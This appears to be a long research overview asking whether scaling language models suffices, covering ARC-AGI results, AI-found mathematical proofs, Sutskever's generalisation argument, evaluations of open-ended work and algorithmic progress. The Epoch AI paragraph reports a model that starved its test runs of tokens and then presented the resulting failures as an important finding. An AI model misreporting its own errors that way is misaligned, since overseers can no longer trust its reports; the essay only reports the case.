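ProbComp (2026), a project based on probabilistic programming research at MIT, calls its approach "scaling AI the human way". It hopes to build systems that learn in real time from one or a few unlabelled examples, use tens of watts and report how uncertain they are. It says its tools need about a twentieth as much code as expert handwritten programs, and that special hardware can be 100 to 10,000 times more power-efficient.

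The first of those savings is relative to other ways of writing the same probabilistic program, and the second applies only to probabilistic workloads, so we can't infer from either how much power such a system would need to do a language model's job. ProbComp reports better results than machine learning in several fields, but it has not reported a system that can handle as wide a range of tasks as a language model. People also write part of each program, so the approach depends on well-chosen structure, just as AXIOM depends on its built-in objects.

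### What the ARC-AGI tests measure

The ARC-AGI tests are the best evidence on program search because each puzzle has its own rule, so memorising answers doesn't help. Solving them takes only basic ideas that nearly everyone has, such as objects, counting and symmetry. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, describes three versions of the tests in its technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

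| Version | Task | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | Infer a rule from a few pairs of grids, then apply it; takes a person about 30 seconds | Learning a new rule from very little data |
| ARC-AGI-2 (2025) | The same format, usually with several rules combined; takes a person about 300 seconds | Reasoning in several steps |
| ARC-AGI-3 (2026) | Play an unfamiliar game with no instructions or stated goal | Exploring, modelling, choosing goals and planning |

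The foundation says that people can solve 100% of ARC-AGI-3, meaning that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. On the earlier tests, individuals averaged 64% on the harder public set of ARC-AGI-1, according to a 2024 study by Solim LeGris and colleagues, and about 60% on ARC-AGI-2, according to the foundation's own testing.

In ARC-AGI-3, the score for a level is (h/a)², where h is roughly the median number of actions used by people who completed it and a is the number the AI used. An AI that needs twice as many actions as a person gets 25%, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. The score doesn't count computation, so it measures how much experience of the game the AI needs.

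### Small systems

Tiny neural networks produced some surprising results in 2025. ARC Prize (2025) gave its top paper award to Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's Tiny Recursive Model, which has only 7 million parameters. The model starts with a draft answer and a list of numbers used as a scratchpad. It updates the scratchpad several times using the puzzle and the draft, then uses the scratchpad to revise the draft, and repeats both steps up to 16 times. It scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2.

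Isaac Liao's CompressARC has 76,000 parameters. For each puzzle, it starts with random parameters and uses gradient descent to find a short description of the examples, on the theory that the shortest description captures the puzzle's rule. It solved 20% of ARC-AGI-1, taking about 20 minutes per puzzle on a gaming GPU. ARC Prize sees both models as a form of program search in which the program is a set of network weights.

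Recursion may not be what makes these models work. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde describes training a small ordinary transformer from scratch in an hour and a half. The transformer scored 44% on ARC-AGI-1 and 7% on ARC-AGI-2, almost the same as the Tiny Recursive Model. All three systems train on the test puzzles' own examples before answering.

Case and Danger built AlexNot, a program search that uses no neural network. It solved 13.3% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles for $0.000035 each. Combined with NVARC, the neural system that had won the 2025 contest with 24%, it scored 31.5%, so the two evidently solve some different puzzles. Case and Danger think that using more symbolic methods would make AI systems cheaper and easier to check, though they don't want the field to go back to purely symbolic AI.

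### How specialised systems lost their lead

A brute-force search over handwritten operations won the first ARC-AGI contest in 2020 with a score of about 20%, and similar programs dominated for the next three years. In 2024 the best contest score rose to 53.5% through test-time training, in which a network trains briefly on a puzzle's examples before answering. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7% that December.

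Much the same happened with ARC-AGI-2. In 2025 the best results came from searches built around language models. *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) reports scores of 29.4% for Jeremy Berman's search, which evolved instructions in English, and 26.0% for Eric Pang's, which evolved Python programs and saved useful functions for later. The company Poetiq used a similar loop to raise the score of Google's Gemini 3 Pro from 31% to 54%, which increased the cost per puzzle from $0.81 to $31. Less than a year later, several frontier models scored above 90% without an added search.

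The table shows where things stood in early December 2026, based on ARC Prize's *Results* and the contest results that Faisal (2026) reported in *ARC Prize 2026*.

| System | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, standard set-up | ARC-AGI-3, best set-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 98.5% | 95.8% | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5% | 93.8% | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 98.5% | 91.3% | 49.8% | 97.5% |
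| Best contest entries | – | 91.3% | – | 72.6% |
| Best reported small model (76 million parameters) | – | 35.7% | – | – |
| Tiny Recursive Model | 45% | 8% | – | – |
| AlexNot | – | 13.3% | – | – |

The rows are only roughly comparable because the systems were tested on different sets of puzzles. Contest entries also have to run offline on modest hardware, which makes 91.3% impressive. But the best entries are no longer always small or mainly symbolic. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one that scored 87.2% on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard by having an open 176-billion-parameter language model write and test programs. Specialised systems have therefore lost their lead in accuracy, though the smallest are still far cheaper.

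Practice on similar puzzles may explain part of the frontier models' gains. In one test, Gemini 3 used the correct ARC colour code in its reasoning although nobody had told it the code. The foundation concludes that ARC data were well represented in the model's training, and notes that a developer could generate and solve millions of similar puzzles.

ARC-AGI-3 makes this harder because its private games are deliberately different from the public ones. The best frontier model scored 0.5% in March 2026, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September. Developers could have trained these later models on similar games too, but not on the private ones.

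### Language models that write their own symbols

A language model that writes a program, runs it and fixes the errors fits the usual definition of neurosymbolic AI, because a neural network proposes the program and the computer executes it exactly. Marcus made this point in July 2025, arguing that o3 and Grok 4 had accidentally vindicated neurosymbolic AI because they did better on hard tests when they could run code.

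Some results on ARC-AGI-3 seem to support him. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games by itself and 85.1% inside a software framework that let it write Python and keep memories. But memory alone makes a large difference. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes a threefold gain to letting the same model keep its earlier reasoning and condense long conversations. Most of the difference between the standard and best set-ups in the table has a similar cause.

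*Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification …?* (Rodionov, 2026) separated these effects better by comparing four agents on the 25 public games. All four could write and run code. One only had to describe the game in words, while the other three had to maintain a program that simulated it. Two of those three also had to keep simplifying the program, and one of those two had to check it against everything the agent had seen so far.

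| Model and reasoning effort | Description in words | Program | Program, simplified | Program, simplified and checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.2 | 33.5 | 30.6 | 39.2 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.7 | 44.7 | 53.1 | 53.7 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.9 | 51.2 | 58.4 | 65.6 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.5 | 69.7 | 73.1 | 74.8 |

Requiring a program helped in only one of the table's four rows. Checking the program gave the best score in every row, though sometimes by very little. It also used roughly two to three times as many price-weighted tokens as the description in words. A better model or more reasoning usually made a larger difference. In a later test with GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest setting, the agent that used words scored 96.0 and the one that checked its program scored 98.8. Each agent played each game only once, so small differences in the table mean little.

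GPT-6 Astra also produced symbolic structure without being given any. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how it invented an algebraic shorthand to record objects, coordinates, rules and plans in its notes. When it could run code, it wrote a maze solver for one game, added programs for combat and moving guards, and checked their predictions against what happened. In its best set-up at the highest reasoning setting, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. But its top-scoring run cost about $340 a game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted.

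Chollet and Marcus therefore seem to be right that explicit structure helps with unfamiliar problems. The evidence is much weaker for the further claim that people have to design a symbolic system to provide that structure, since large language models increasingly build their own.

### What the advocates say is still missing

Yuan Cao, a former DeepMind scientist who runs the start-up Unreasonable Labs, told the publication Transformer that a language model is like a net that has small holes no matter how tightly it is woven. He thinks a model with fixed parameters can recombine what it has stored but can't produce truly new ideas. He wants to connect the model to a graph of concepts that keeps changing, as he believes human concepts do.

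His company's main demonstration doesn't show this advantage. An engineer asked its system for a 3D-printed sheet that was strong, flexible and light, and it suggested layered scales like those on a butterfly's wing. Two journalists at Transformer got something similar from Claude Opus 4.8, and scientists had been publishing such designs for decades. GPT-6 Astra's shorthand and software also suggest that a model can create new concepts outside its fixed parameters. But Rodionov's agents started each game with an empty workspace, so his results don't show whether a model could build a useful library of concepts over years.

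In 2025 ARC Prize's main criticism was that AI reasoned well only in fields where it already had enough knowledge and could check its answers. It said human reasoning isn't tied to knowledge in this way, and it wanted a method that separated reasoning from knowledge. The results on ARC-AGI-3 weaken this criticism because the benchmark's games avoid language and outside knowledge, but the games are still small, predictable worlds in which every level has a definite solution.

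The foundation now emphasises invention. It accepts that AI can work exhaustively through open problems once someone has formalised them, and cites the proofs of the Riemann hypothesis and of blow-up in the forced Navier–Stokes equations. It is designing ARC-AGI-4, planned for early 2027, to test whether AI can invent new ideas as well as apply known ones.

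## Does the present approach lack something that scale cannot supply?

Most of the rival approaches start from the complaint that language models can't go beyond what people already know, can't learn from a few examples, or can't do open-ended work that no program can check. For each complaint, the table gives results that would count against it and results that would count against the view that scaling will be enough.

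| Alleged gap | Result that would count against the critics | Result that would count against scaling |
|---|---|---|
| New knowledge | A model makes an important discovery that experts had looked for and missed | Much larger models still find only what an expert could have found in a few months |
| Few examples | A model learns an unfamiliar job from about as much practice as a new employee gets | Models trained with 100 times the compute need just as many examples as before |
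| Open-ended work | Models routinely meet employers' standards on work that no program can grade | Scores on checkable tasks rise for years while scores on other work stand still |

### New knowledge

Until 2026, critics could say that AI's mathematical discoveries were small. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) describes how Javier Gómez-Serrano and colleagues gave 67 problems to AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which language models write and improve programs. AlphaEvolve slightly improved on the best known solution for 23 problems, matched it for 36 and fell short on eight. Gómez-Serrano said that an expert might have obtained any one of the results in a few months.

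In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model did much better, disproving a conjecture that Paul Erdős had made in 1946. Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A square grid of a million points, spaced one unit apart, has about two million such pairs. A better spacing gives n^(1 + c/log log n) pairs for some constant c, but c/log log n shrinks towards zero as n grows. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could keep the exponent above 1 by a fixed amount as n grows. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* explains that the model found an infinite family of arrangements with n^(1+δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed number above zero. The Decoder reported that nine outside mathematicians verified the proof.

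The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For decades nobody knew whether a smooth flow could "blow up", reaching infinite speed in a finite time. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a proof that a flow can blow up if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, or roughly 100 years of continuous work in total. On 20 November the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge released a proof, written with heavy help from AI, that a flow can blow up even without an outside force.

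Both proofs have versions that a computer can check. A program such as Lean verifies every step of a formal proof, so people only have to confirm that the formal statement means what mathematicians take it to mean. For the ten results that noze describes, people have to read twelve statements instead of 249 pages.

Credit for the September proof is in dispute. Live Science reports that Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of unpublished work by Buckmaster and Alpöge, who works at Anthropic. OpenAI denies seeing that work and says Buckmaster's prompts to its coding tool in the two months before could not have influenced its model. If Buckmaster is right, the proof is weaker evidence that AI can invent a method, but still good evidence that AI can complete a difficult proof using one. The dispute doesn't affect the unit distance result.

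At least in mathematics, these results refute the claim that language models can't go beyond human knowledge. Yuan Cao's version, that a model can only recombine what it has stored, is true only if "recombining" includes finding a construction that specialists had missed for 80 years, and in that sense most human mathematics is recombination too. Silver and Sutton doubted only that imitation would be enough, which is consistent with these results. Today's reasoning models also learn by reinforcement, so their success partly supports Silver and Sutton's view.

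People still chose these problems, however, so a critic can argue that AI doesn't come up with good questions. Anthropic reported a partial exception in August. Its model Claude failed to settle the Riemann hypothesis but proved something new about the zeros of the zeta function, which the hypothesis concerns. Two of Anthropic's mathematicians examined the work, and Claude produced a Lean version with another member of staff. Nobody had asked for the result Claude noticed, but it extended mathematicians' existing ideas. A model would provide stronger evidence against the critics if it proposed a question or concept that mathematicians took up and found fruitful.

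### Sutskever's argument

Ilya Sutskever, who founded Safe Superintelligence after leaving OpenAI, thinks the basic problem is how models learn. In November 2025 he told Patel, in *Ilya Sutskever*, that models "generalize dramatically worse than people", meaning that they are much worse at applying what they have learned to cases unlike those they trained on.

Sutskever was trying to explain why models did so well on hard tests yet had so little economic effect. He described a coding assistant that introduces a second bug while fixing the first, then brings back the first while fixing the second. He compared models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique. Another student practises for 100 hours, also does well, and will probably have the better career. He said models resemble the first student because companies collect every programming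 problem they can find and then generate more. He also suspected that companies design their practice tasks with public tests in mind, which would raise test scores more than usefulness.

This is why Sutskever thinks AI has returned to an "age of research". He says researchers tried many ideas from about 2012 to 2020, and then companies mostly scaled up pretraining until 2025 because it was a low-risk way to invest. But the supply of data is finite. Reinforcement learning can use a lot of compute, but a model may take thousands of steps to receive a single score, so it learns relatively little from each attempt. Sutskever expects that 100 times more scale would make a difference but would not transform everything.

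Nobody can check this prediction until about the autumn of 2028, when training compute will reach 100 times its late-2025 level if it keeps growing 5× a year. Some of Sutskever's evidence is already out of date. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, finds that the newest models still fall well behind people in parts of many tasks, but no longer mainly because of simple errors. Sutskever says he has ideas about how to make models generalise better but can't discuss them in public, so outsiders can assess only his diagnosis.

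### Human and model training data

Language models learn from far more words than people do. The organisers of the BabyLM Challenge, a contest to train language models on child-sized amounts of text, estimate that children hear 2 to 7 million words a year, so a 12-year-old has heard fewer than 100 million. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens, or 11 trillion words, which is more than 100,000 times as many. Even someone who also read for three hours a day for 20 years would take in only about 330 million more words, and Llama 3 would still have had about 26,000 times as many.

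The figures for driving are similar. The Transformer article's writer had to log 50 supervised hours to get a licence in Florida, which is about 1,500 miles at 30 miles an hour. Waymo's cars have covered over 130,000 times that distance. But they add to the total whenever they carry passengers, so the ratio overstates how much experience Waymo needed to reach its present standard.

Counting words also leaves out everything children learn by looking. LeCun has estimated that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, during which the optic nerves carried roughly 2 megabytes a second, or about 10^14 bytes in total. This is somewhat more than the 6 × 10^13 bytes in Llama 3's training text. But much of what a child sees is repetitive, and children born blind still learn to talk and reason, so sight can't explain why people need so little language to learn one.

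### Whether to count evolution

Evolution may have equipped people with some of what they would otherwise have to learn. Sutskever accepts this for vision, hearing and movement. He recalls that at five he could recognise cars well enough to drive, so a teenager who learns to drive in ten hours is building on abilities they have had for years. But mathematics and coding are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them. Since people still learn them reliably, Sutskever concludes that people "might just have better machine learning, period".

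Adam Marblestone is less sure that people are better learners in general. He told Transformer that they may only be better at learning what matters in the human world. Newborns prefer to look at face-like patterns within minutes of birth, for example, but that bias wouldn't help anyone predict how a protein folds.

Sutskever's argument from mathematics also rules out less than it seems to, because people may owe some of their skill at learning mathematics to evolution even though they didn't inherit any mathematics. He described a man whose brain damage had left him without emotions. The man could still speak well and solve puzzles, but he took hours to choose his socks and made very bad financial decisions. Sutskever suggests that emotions work partly as a value function, an estimate of how well things are going before the final result is known, and that evolution built them in. An inherited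 sense of progress would help in new fields too, since a mathematician who feels that a proof is going nowhere can abandon it early.

The human genome's 750 megabytes are about 1/80,000 the size of Llama 3's training text, so evolution can't have supplied a substitute for pretraining. Evolution helps explain why people learn efficiently, but engineers would still have to find a comparable method for models to learn as efficiently.

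Pretraining is also a kind of inheritance. A trained model given a new task is more like an educated adult than a newborn, and the gap between model and adult looks much smaller. With a powerful set of tools, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, according to Fortune (2026), meaning it learned the games in about as few actions as people do. A harder test would put a model in a job for several months, with rules and customers absent from its training data, and compare its progress with a new employee's.

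### What a system can do and how cheaply it learns

A system has a capability gap if it lacks an ability that no amount of the present kind of training would give it. It has an efficiency gap if it can acquire the ability but needs more data, computing power or human effort than a person would. Waymo's cars can drive, so their enormous mileage is evidence of an efficiency gap. The mathematical results show what AI can do, but not that it learned mathematics efficiently.

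Sutskever thinks a value function would make reinforcement learning more efficient, but that developers can do the same things without one, "just more slowly". He considers poor generalisation a more fundamental problem. But a model that generalises poorly can still become competent if its developers train it on enough different cases, which Amodei expects them to do.

A model's need for large amounts of training data matters less when many copies share the training, whereas each person has to be educated separately. If a company runs a million copies of a model trained on 11 trillion words, the training comes to 11 million words per copy, less than a child hears in a few years. Sharing the training helps with skills that many customers need, such as programming in a common language, but not with knowledge that only one customer has.

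When a model needs more examples than a person to learn a task, it can end up unable to learn the task in practice. Suppose a person needs ten examples and a model needs 10,000. If the task is a coding exercise, a laboratory can generate 10,000 exercises and check the answers automatically. If the task is choosing a research direction for a company, and each choice takes a year to evaluate, nobody can collect 10,000 examples. Scaling could then fail even though the learning method would work with unlimited data.

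### Open-ended work

The critics' best evidence comes from work that is hard to check. Epoch AI has tested models on tasks its own employees do, grading the results by the standards it applies to their work. In the October round, it gave six models 11 tasks, ranging from graphic design to writing short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the requirements on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

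Models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that needed judgement. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. Fable 5.1 crammed too much information into a graphic that was supposed to match Epoch's style, although it had many examples. But Hong and colleagues had to drop one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try.

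By November there were newer models to test. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, and that no model fully met the standard on any task. If the two rounds are comparable, Anthropic's best model improved by 17 points in about a month, while OpenAI's didn't improve. The two new models roughly tie on Epoch AI's index of benchmark scores, so the index evidently doesn't measure something that matters in real work. In research tasks, models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and struggle to pick out the main findings. On one task, analysing a data centre, two Claude models reached the level of a contractor.

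A model can score 82% on average and still fail every task, because one serious mistake is enough to spoil a piece of work. If a task has ten requirements and a model meets each one 82% of the time, independently of the others, it will meet all ten in about 14% of attempts. At 95% per requirement, it will meet all ten in about 60% of attempts, and at 99%, in about 90%. A fairly small improvement in the average could therefore turn many failures into finished work, although the requirements the model still misses may be the hardest ones.

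The evaluation group METR found a similar pattern. Its chart had shown that the length of tasks models can complete was doubling every four months. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated the chart in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, adding longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities are still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

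### Whether the gap is growing

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but point out that most tests of whether AI can automate AI research use tasks that are easy to verify. When they first tested AI agents on open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers.

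Data from inside AI companies give their view some support. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the length of task that models reliably complete at OpenAI and Google with the length that benchmark scores imply. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark estimate is 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. A model with a benchmark estimate of 33 hours would therefore manage about one hour of real work at OpenAI. The internal figure also grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations predicted. These ratios depend on Naam's method of converting one set of scores into another, but only a very large error in that method would remove the gap.

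However, AI is also getting better at open-ended work. The Remote Labor Index consists of real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis, and human judges decide whether the AI's work is at least as good as a paid professional's. When the index came out, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Claude Fable 5 later reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Better software around the model may explain part of the gain, but the model was still trained in broadly the present way. The chasm can grow while AI improves on both sides of it, so its growth alone doesn't show that scaling has reached a limit.

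A more direct test is whether models can learn to judge open-ended work. Reinforcement learning needs a score. When no program can supply one, a laboratory can use another model as the grader, but only if that model can tell good work from bad. Hong found that models preferred their own output to better human work, and METR's results on philosophical arguments suggest the same weakness. A model trained by such a grader would learn the grader's mistakes. Human experts could grade instead, but they are slow and expensive, which brings back the problem of learning cost.

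If larger models become better judges of open-ended work, laboratories can use them to train models for it, and the gap should close without a new paradigm. If models' judgement stays poor through several more generations while their proofs and programs keep improving, the critics will have much stronger evidence that something is missing.

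## Would a better method replace scaling or be scaled up itself?

If researchers find a method that closes one of these gaps, the large laboratories could train it on the computers they already own, as Alexander expects, or it could need so little computing power that those computers stop mattering. The outcome depends largely on how the method's advantage changes as training runs get bigger.

### A shifted curve and a steeper one

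Suppose an old method's error, meaning the part of the loss that better training could remove, halves with every 10,000-fold increase in training compute. One hypothetical rival, the shifted method, needs a tenth of the old method's compute to reach any given error. Another, the steeper method, is no better than the old one at 10^16 FLOP, but its error halves with every 1,000-fold increase in compute.

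| Training compute (FLOP) | Error, old method | Error, shifted method | Error, steeper method | Saving, shifted method | Saving, steeper method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^16 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 10× | None |
| 10^19 | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 10× | 10× |
| 10^22 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 10× | 100× |
| 10^25 | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.13 | 10× | 1,000× |

A researcher who tested both methods at 10^16 FLOP would keep the shifted one and discard the steeper one, even though the steeper one is far better at frontier scale. The researcher could just as easily make the opposite mistake and keep a method that is better only at small scale. For example, a method that saved 10× compute at 10^16 FLOP but needed 100,000 times as much compute to halve its error would be no better than the old method at 10^21 FLOP, and worse beyond that.

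A test at one size is weak evidence about how a method performs at large scale. On the game Hunt, the reinforcement learning agent BBF needed about ten times as many steps as AXIOM to reach the same level. This saving was measured at 10,000 steps, and it could grow on harder games with millions of steps, or disappear once BBF had enough experience to learn what AXIOM's designers built in.

Language model developers deal with this by testing at several sizes. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a "scaling ladder" of models. For each proposed change, the Beam team calculated how much compute the old recipe would have needed to reach the same loss, and accepted the change only if the gain held up from one size to the next. They also shrank the datasets for the smaller models so that those models repeated their data about as many times as the final one would. Epoch AI quotes Alex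 Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale."

### What drove past algorithmic progress

The best-known estimate of algorithmic progress assumes that better methods shift the scaling curve without changing its slope. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) fitted a version of the Chinchilla law in which every parameter and token counts for more each year. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given performance halves about every eight months, a figure many forecasts use. Some versions in which the exponents could change fitted almost as well, so it is hard to distinguish a shift from a change of slope using the historical data.

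Ho's estimate implies a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. To find the causes, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, replaced the modern components of a small transformer with older ones. Most of the modern components improved efficiency by less than 2×. Together with the move from the LSTM, they improved it by 7.9×, less than the 21.7× obtained by multiplying the separate gains, so the improvements partly overlap. Even with generous allowances for better data and other untested changes, the total gain at this scale stayed below 100×.

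They then trained LSTMs and transformers of different sizes. The removable part of the loss fell in proportion to C^(−0.093) for the modern transformer and C^(−0.067) for the LSTM, where C is training compute. On these figures, the transformer's compute advantage at equal loss grows as C^(1 − 0.067/0.093), or C^0.28, so it nearly doubles with each tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute. Newer components shifted the transformer's curve but hardly changed its slope, as a transformer with components from around 2017 already had an exponent of 0.089.

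Extending these curves to a typical 2023 budget of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP gives the following savings.

| Change | Compute saved |
|---|---|
| LSTM to early transformer | 352× |
| Better balance between parameters and data (Chinchilla) | 3.7× |
| All improvements that save the same at every size | 2.6× |
| Total | About 3,360× |

The total is very uncertain because the largest model in these experiments had only 29 million parameters. Making the gap between the two exponents up to 25% larger or smaller gives totals from 485× to 35,860×, even if the curves still match the measured results at 10^16 FLOP. The finding that a couple of changes account for most of the progress is more robust.

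If it is right, part of what forecasters record as algorithmic progress is growth in compute, applied to the transformer, an idea from 2017. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of increasingly large transformers that all use the same methods. The series seems to become 63% more efficient every year when compared with LSTMs, but doesn't improve at all when compared with ordinary transformers. A forecaster who multiplies the growth of compute by the growth of efficiency is assuming that efficiency would keep growing if compute stopped growing.

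Work in 2026 has mostly strengthened the case for steeper slopes. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* looks at mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the network for each token. Gundlach and colleagues credited it with a constant saving of 2×, but two other studies found larger savings that grew with scale. One found 7× at 10^22 FLOP, and the other found 20× at 10^20 FLOP. Using an earlier version of Gundlach's results, Forethought also estimates that efficiency would have doubled about every 13 months since 2017, instead of every seven, if training runs had stayed at 10^18 FLOP.

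The main rival explanation for algorithmic progress is better data, which Beren Millidge proposed in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025). *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) tested this by pairing model recipes with public datasets from different years. At 10^19 FLOP, better data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0 between 2019 and 2025, and better recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. Patel and Han measured performance on ten fairly easy benchmarks, and they warn that careful data selection may matter less for large models, which have room to learn from almost anything.

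Byrnes also gives data the largest share in his estimate for a single case. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, he considers nanochat, a small model that matches OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2. Training nanochat costs $73, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2. He suggests that this 600-fold saving might break down into 8× from data, 6× from cheaper hardware, 5× from learning algorithms and 2.5× from engineering.

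At the frontier, however, greater scale alone accounts for more than all of the rise in the best models' benchmark scores, according to *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026). Among small models, shared progress and company-specific methods together let developers reach roughly the same score with about a fiftieth of the training compute. The leading companies have used the same knowledge to build better models rather than cheaper ones.

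### Alternatives to the transformer

The computation that attention requires grows with the square of a text's length. State-space models such as Mamba, and related recurrent designs, instead keep a running summary of fixed size, so their computation grows only in proportion to the length. They also use less memory on long texts. At 32,000 tokens, one common kind of attention layer stores about 120 times as much as the recurrent layer in the Allen Institute for AI's Olmo Hybrid. But a fixed-size summary can't hold everything, so recurrent models are bad at recalling an arbitrary earlier detail. Transformers, for their part, are bad at keeping track of something that changes many times. Hybrid models contain both kinds of layer.

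Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Olmo Hybrid*, made the cleanest large comparison. They replaced three quarters of the attention layers in a 7-billion-parameter transformer with recurrent layers and trained the resulting hybrid on up to 6 trillion tokens. The hybrid reached the same loss as the original with 35% fewer tokens. After a further stage of training, it did better than the original in every main group of tests, though slightly worse on two held-out tests of coding and mathematics.

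In smaller experiments, Merrill and colleagues found no reliable difference between the exponents of the two designs. When they gave both designs the same exponent, 0.22, the constant B in the Chinchilla law fell from 94.9 for the transformer to 83.7 for the hybrid. The data needed for a given effect varies as B^(1/0.22), so this small drop saves about 44% of the tokens. The hybrid therefore shifts the scaling curve, which is useful but no reason to stop scaling. There may also be limits to how much full attention a hybrid can give up. Its recurrent layers belong to a family called linear attention, and *A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention* (2026) proves that even exponentially many extra layers of this kind bring only a marginal gain on a task that requires applying many functions in sequence.

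Diffusion language models start with hidden tokens and fill in several at a time, while ordinary (autoregressive) models predict one token after another. This makes diffusion models faster to run, and open ones produce text about 2.5 times as fast as autoregressive models of similar accuracy. But an influential 2025 study found that diffusion models needed 16 times as much training compute to match an autoregressive model. Wang, He and colleagues (2026) trained about 1,700 models to check this figure in *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models*.

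| Diffusion model | Training compute needed to match an ordinary model |
|---|---|
| Whole text at once, older way of measuring loss | 17.8× |
| Whole text at once, exact loss | 12.8× |
| Blocks of 32 tokens, improved design | 7.8× |
| Blocks of 8 tokens, improved design | 4.6× |
| Blocks of 4 tokens, improved design | 3.0× |

About a third of the original gap came from the way researchers had measured the loss. Shrinking the blocks removes much of the rest, but it also reduces the number of tokens the model can write at once. The whole-text model's loss falls slightly faster with compute than the ordinary model's, with an exponent of 0.0659 against 0.0618. But it starts so far behind that, if both curves continued unchanged, it would catch up only at around 10^37 FLOP, which no developer will reach in any period that forecasts cover.

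Hybrids are already among the best open models. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. According to SemiAnalysis, it uses full attention in every fourth layer and the last one, and linear attention in the others. Another Chinese model, GLM-5.3-Flash, seems to use Kimi's design in 34 of its 45 layers, according to *Kimi 和 DeepSeek，为什么出现在同一张模型架构图里？* (李, 2026). In *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, Raschka sees a similar trend towards more efficient components in Nvidia's Nemotron 3 and DeepSeek V4. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the designs of their best models, so outsiders don't know how far they have followed this trend.

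### The hardware lottery

Comparing methods at equal compute favours those that use chips inefficiently, because compute is measured in operations rather than money. Suppose a new method needs a tenth as many operations as a transformer but runs at 1% of a chip's top speed, while the transformer runs at 40%. The new method would cost four times as much to train.

Sara Hooker, a computer scientist who led research at the AI company Cohere and later co-founded Adaption Labs, made this problem famous in her essay *The Hardware Lottery* (2020). She argues that an idea can win because it suits the chips and software of its time, even if other ideas are better. Her main example is neural networks. Researchers had most of the key ideas by the late 1980s, but ordinary processors ran the networks too slowly. Graphics chips, which were designed for video games, later turned out to suit them very well.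 In 2012, researchers at Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that learned to recognise cats. A year later, another group trained a network of similar size on three machines with graphics chips.

Chipmakers now design their products for transformers, so a new method has to compete on hardware that wasn't built for it. This could delay a good method for years. But bad methods can also run slowly, so poor performance on today's chips isn't evidence that a method is worth designing new chips for.

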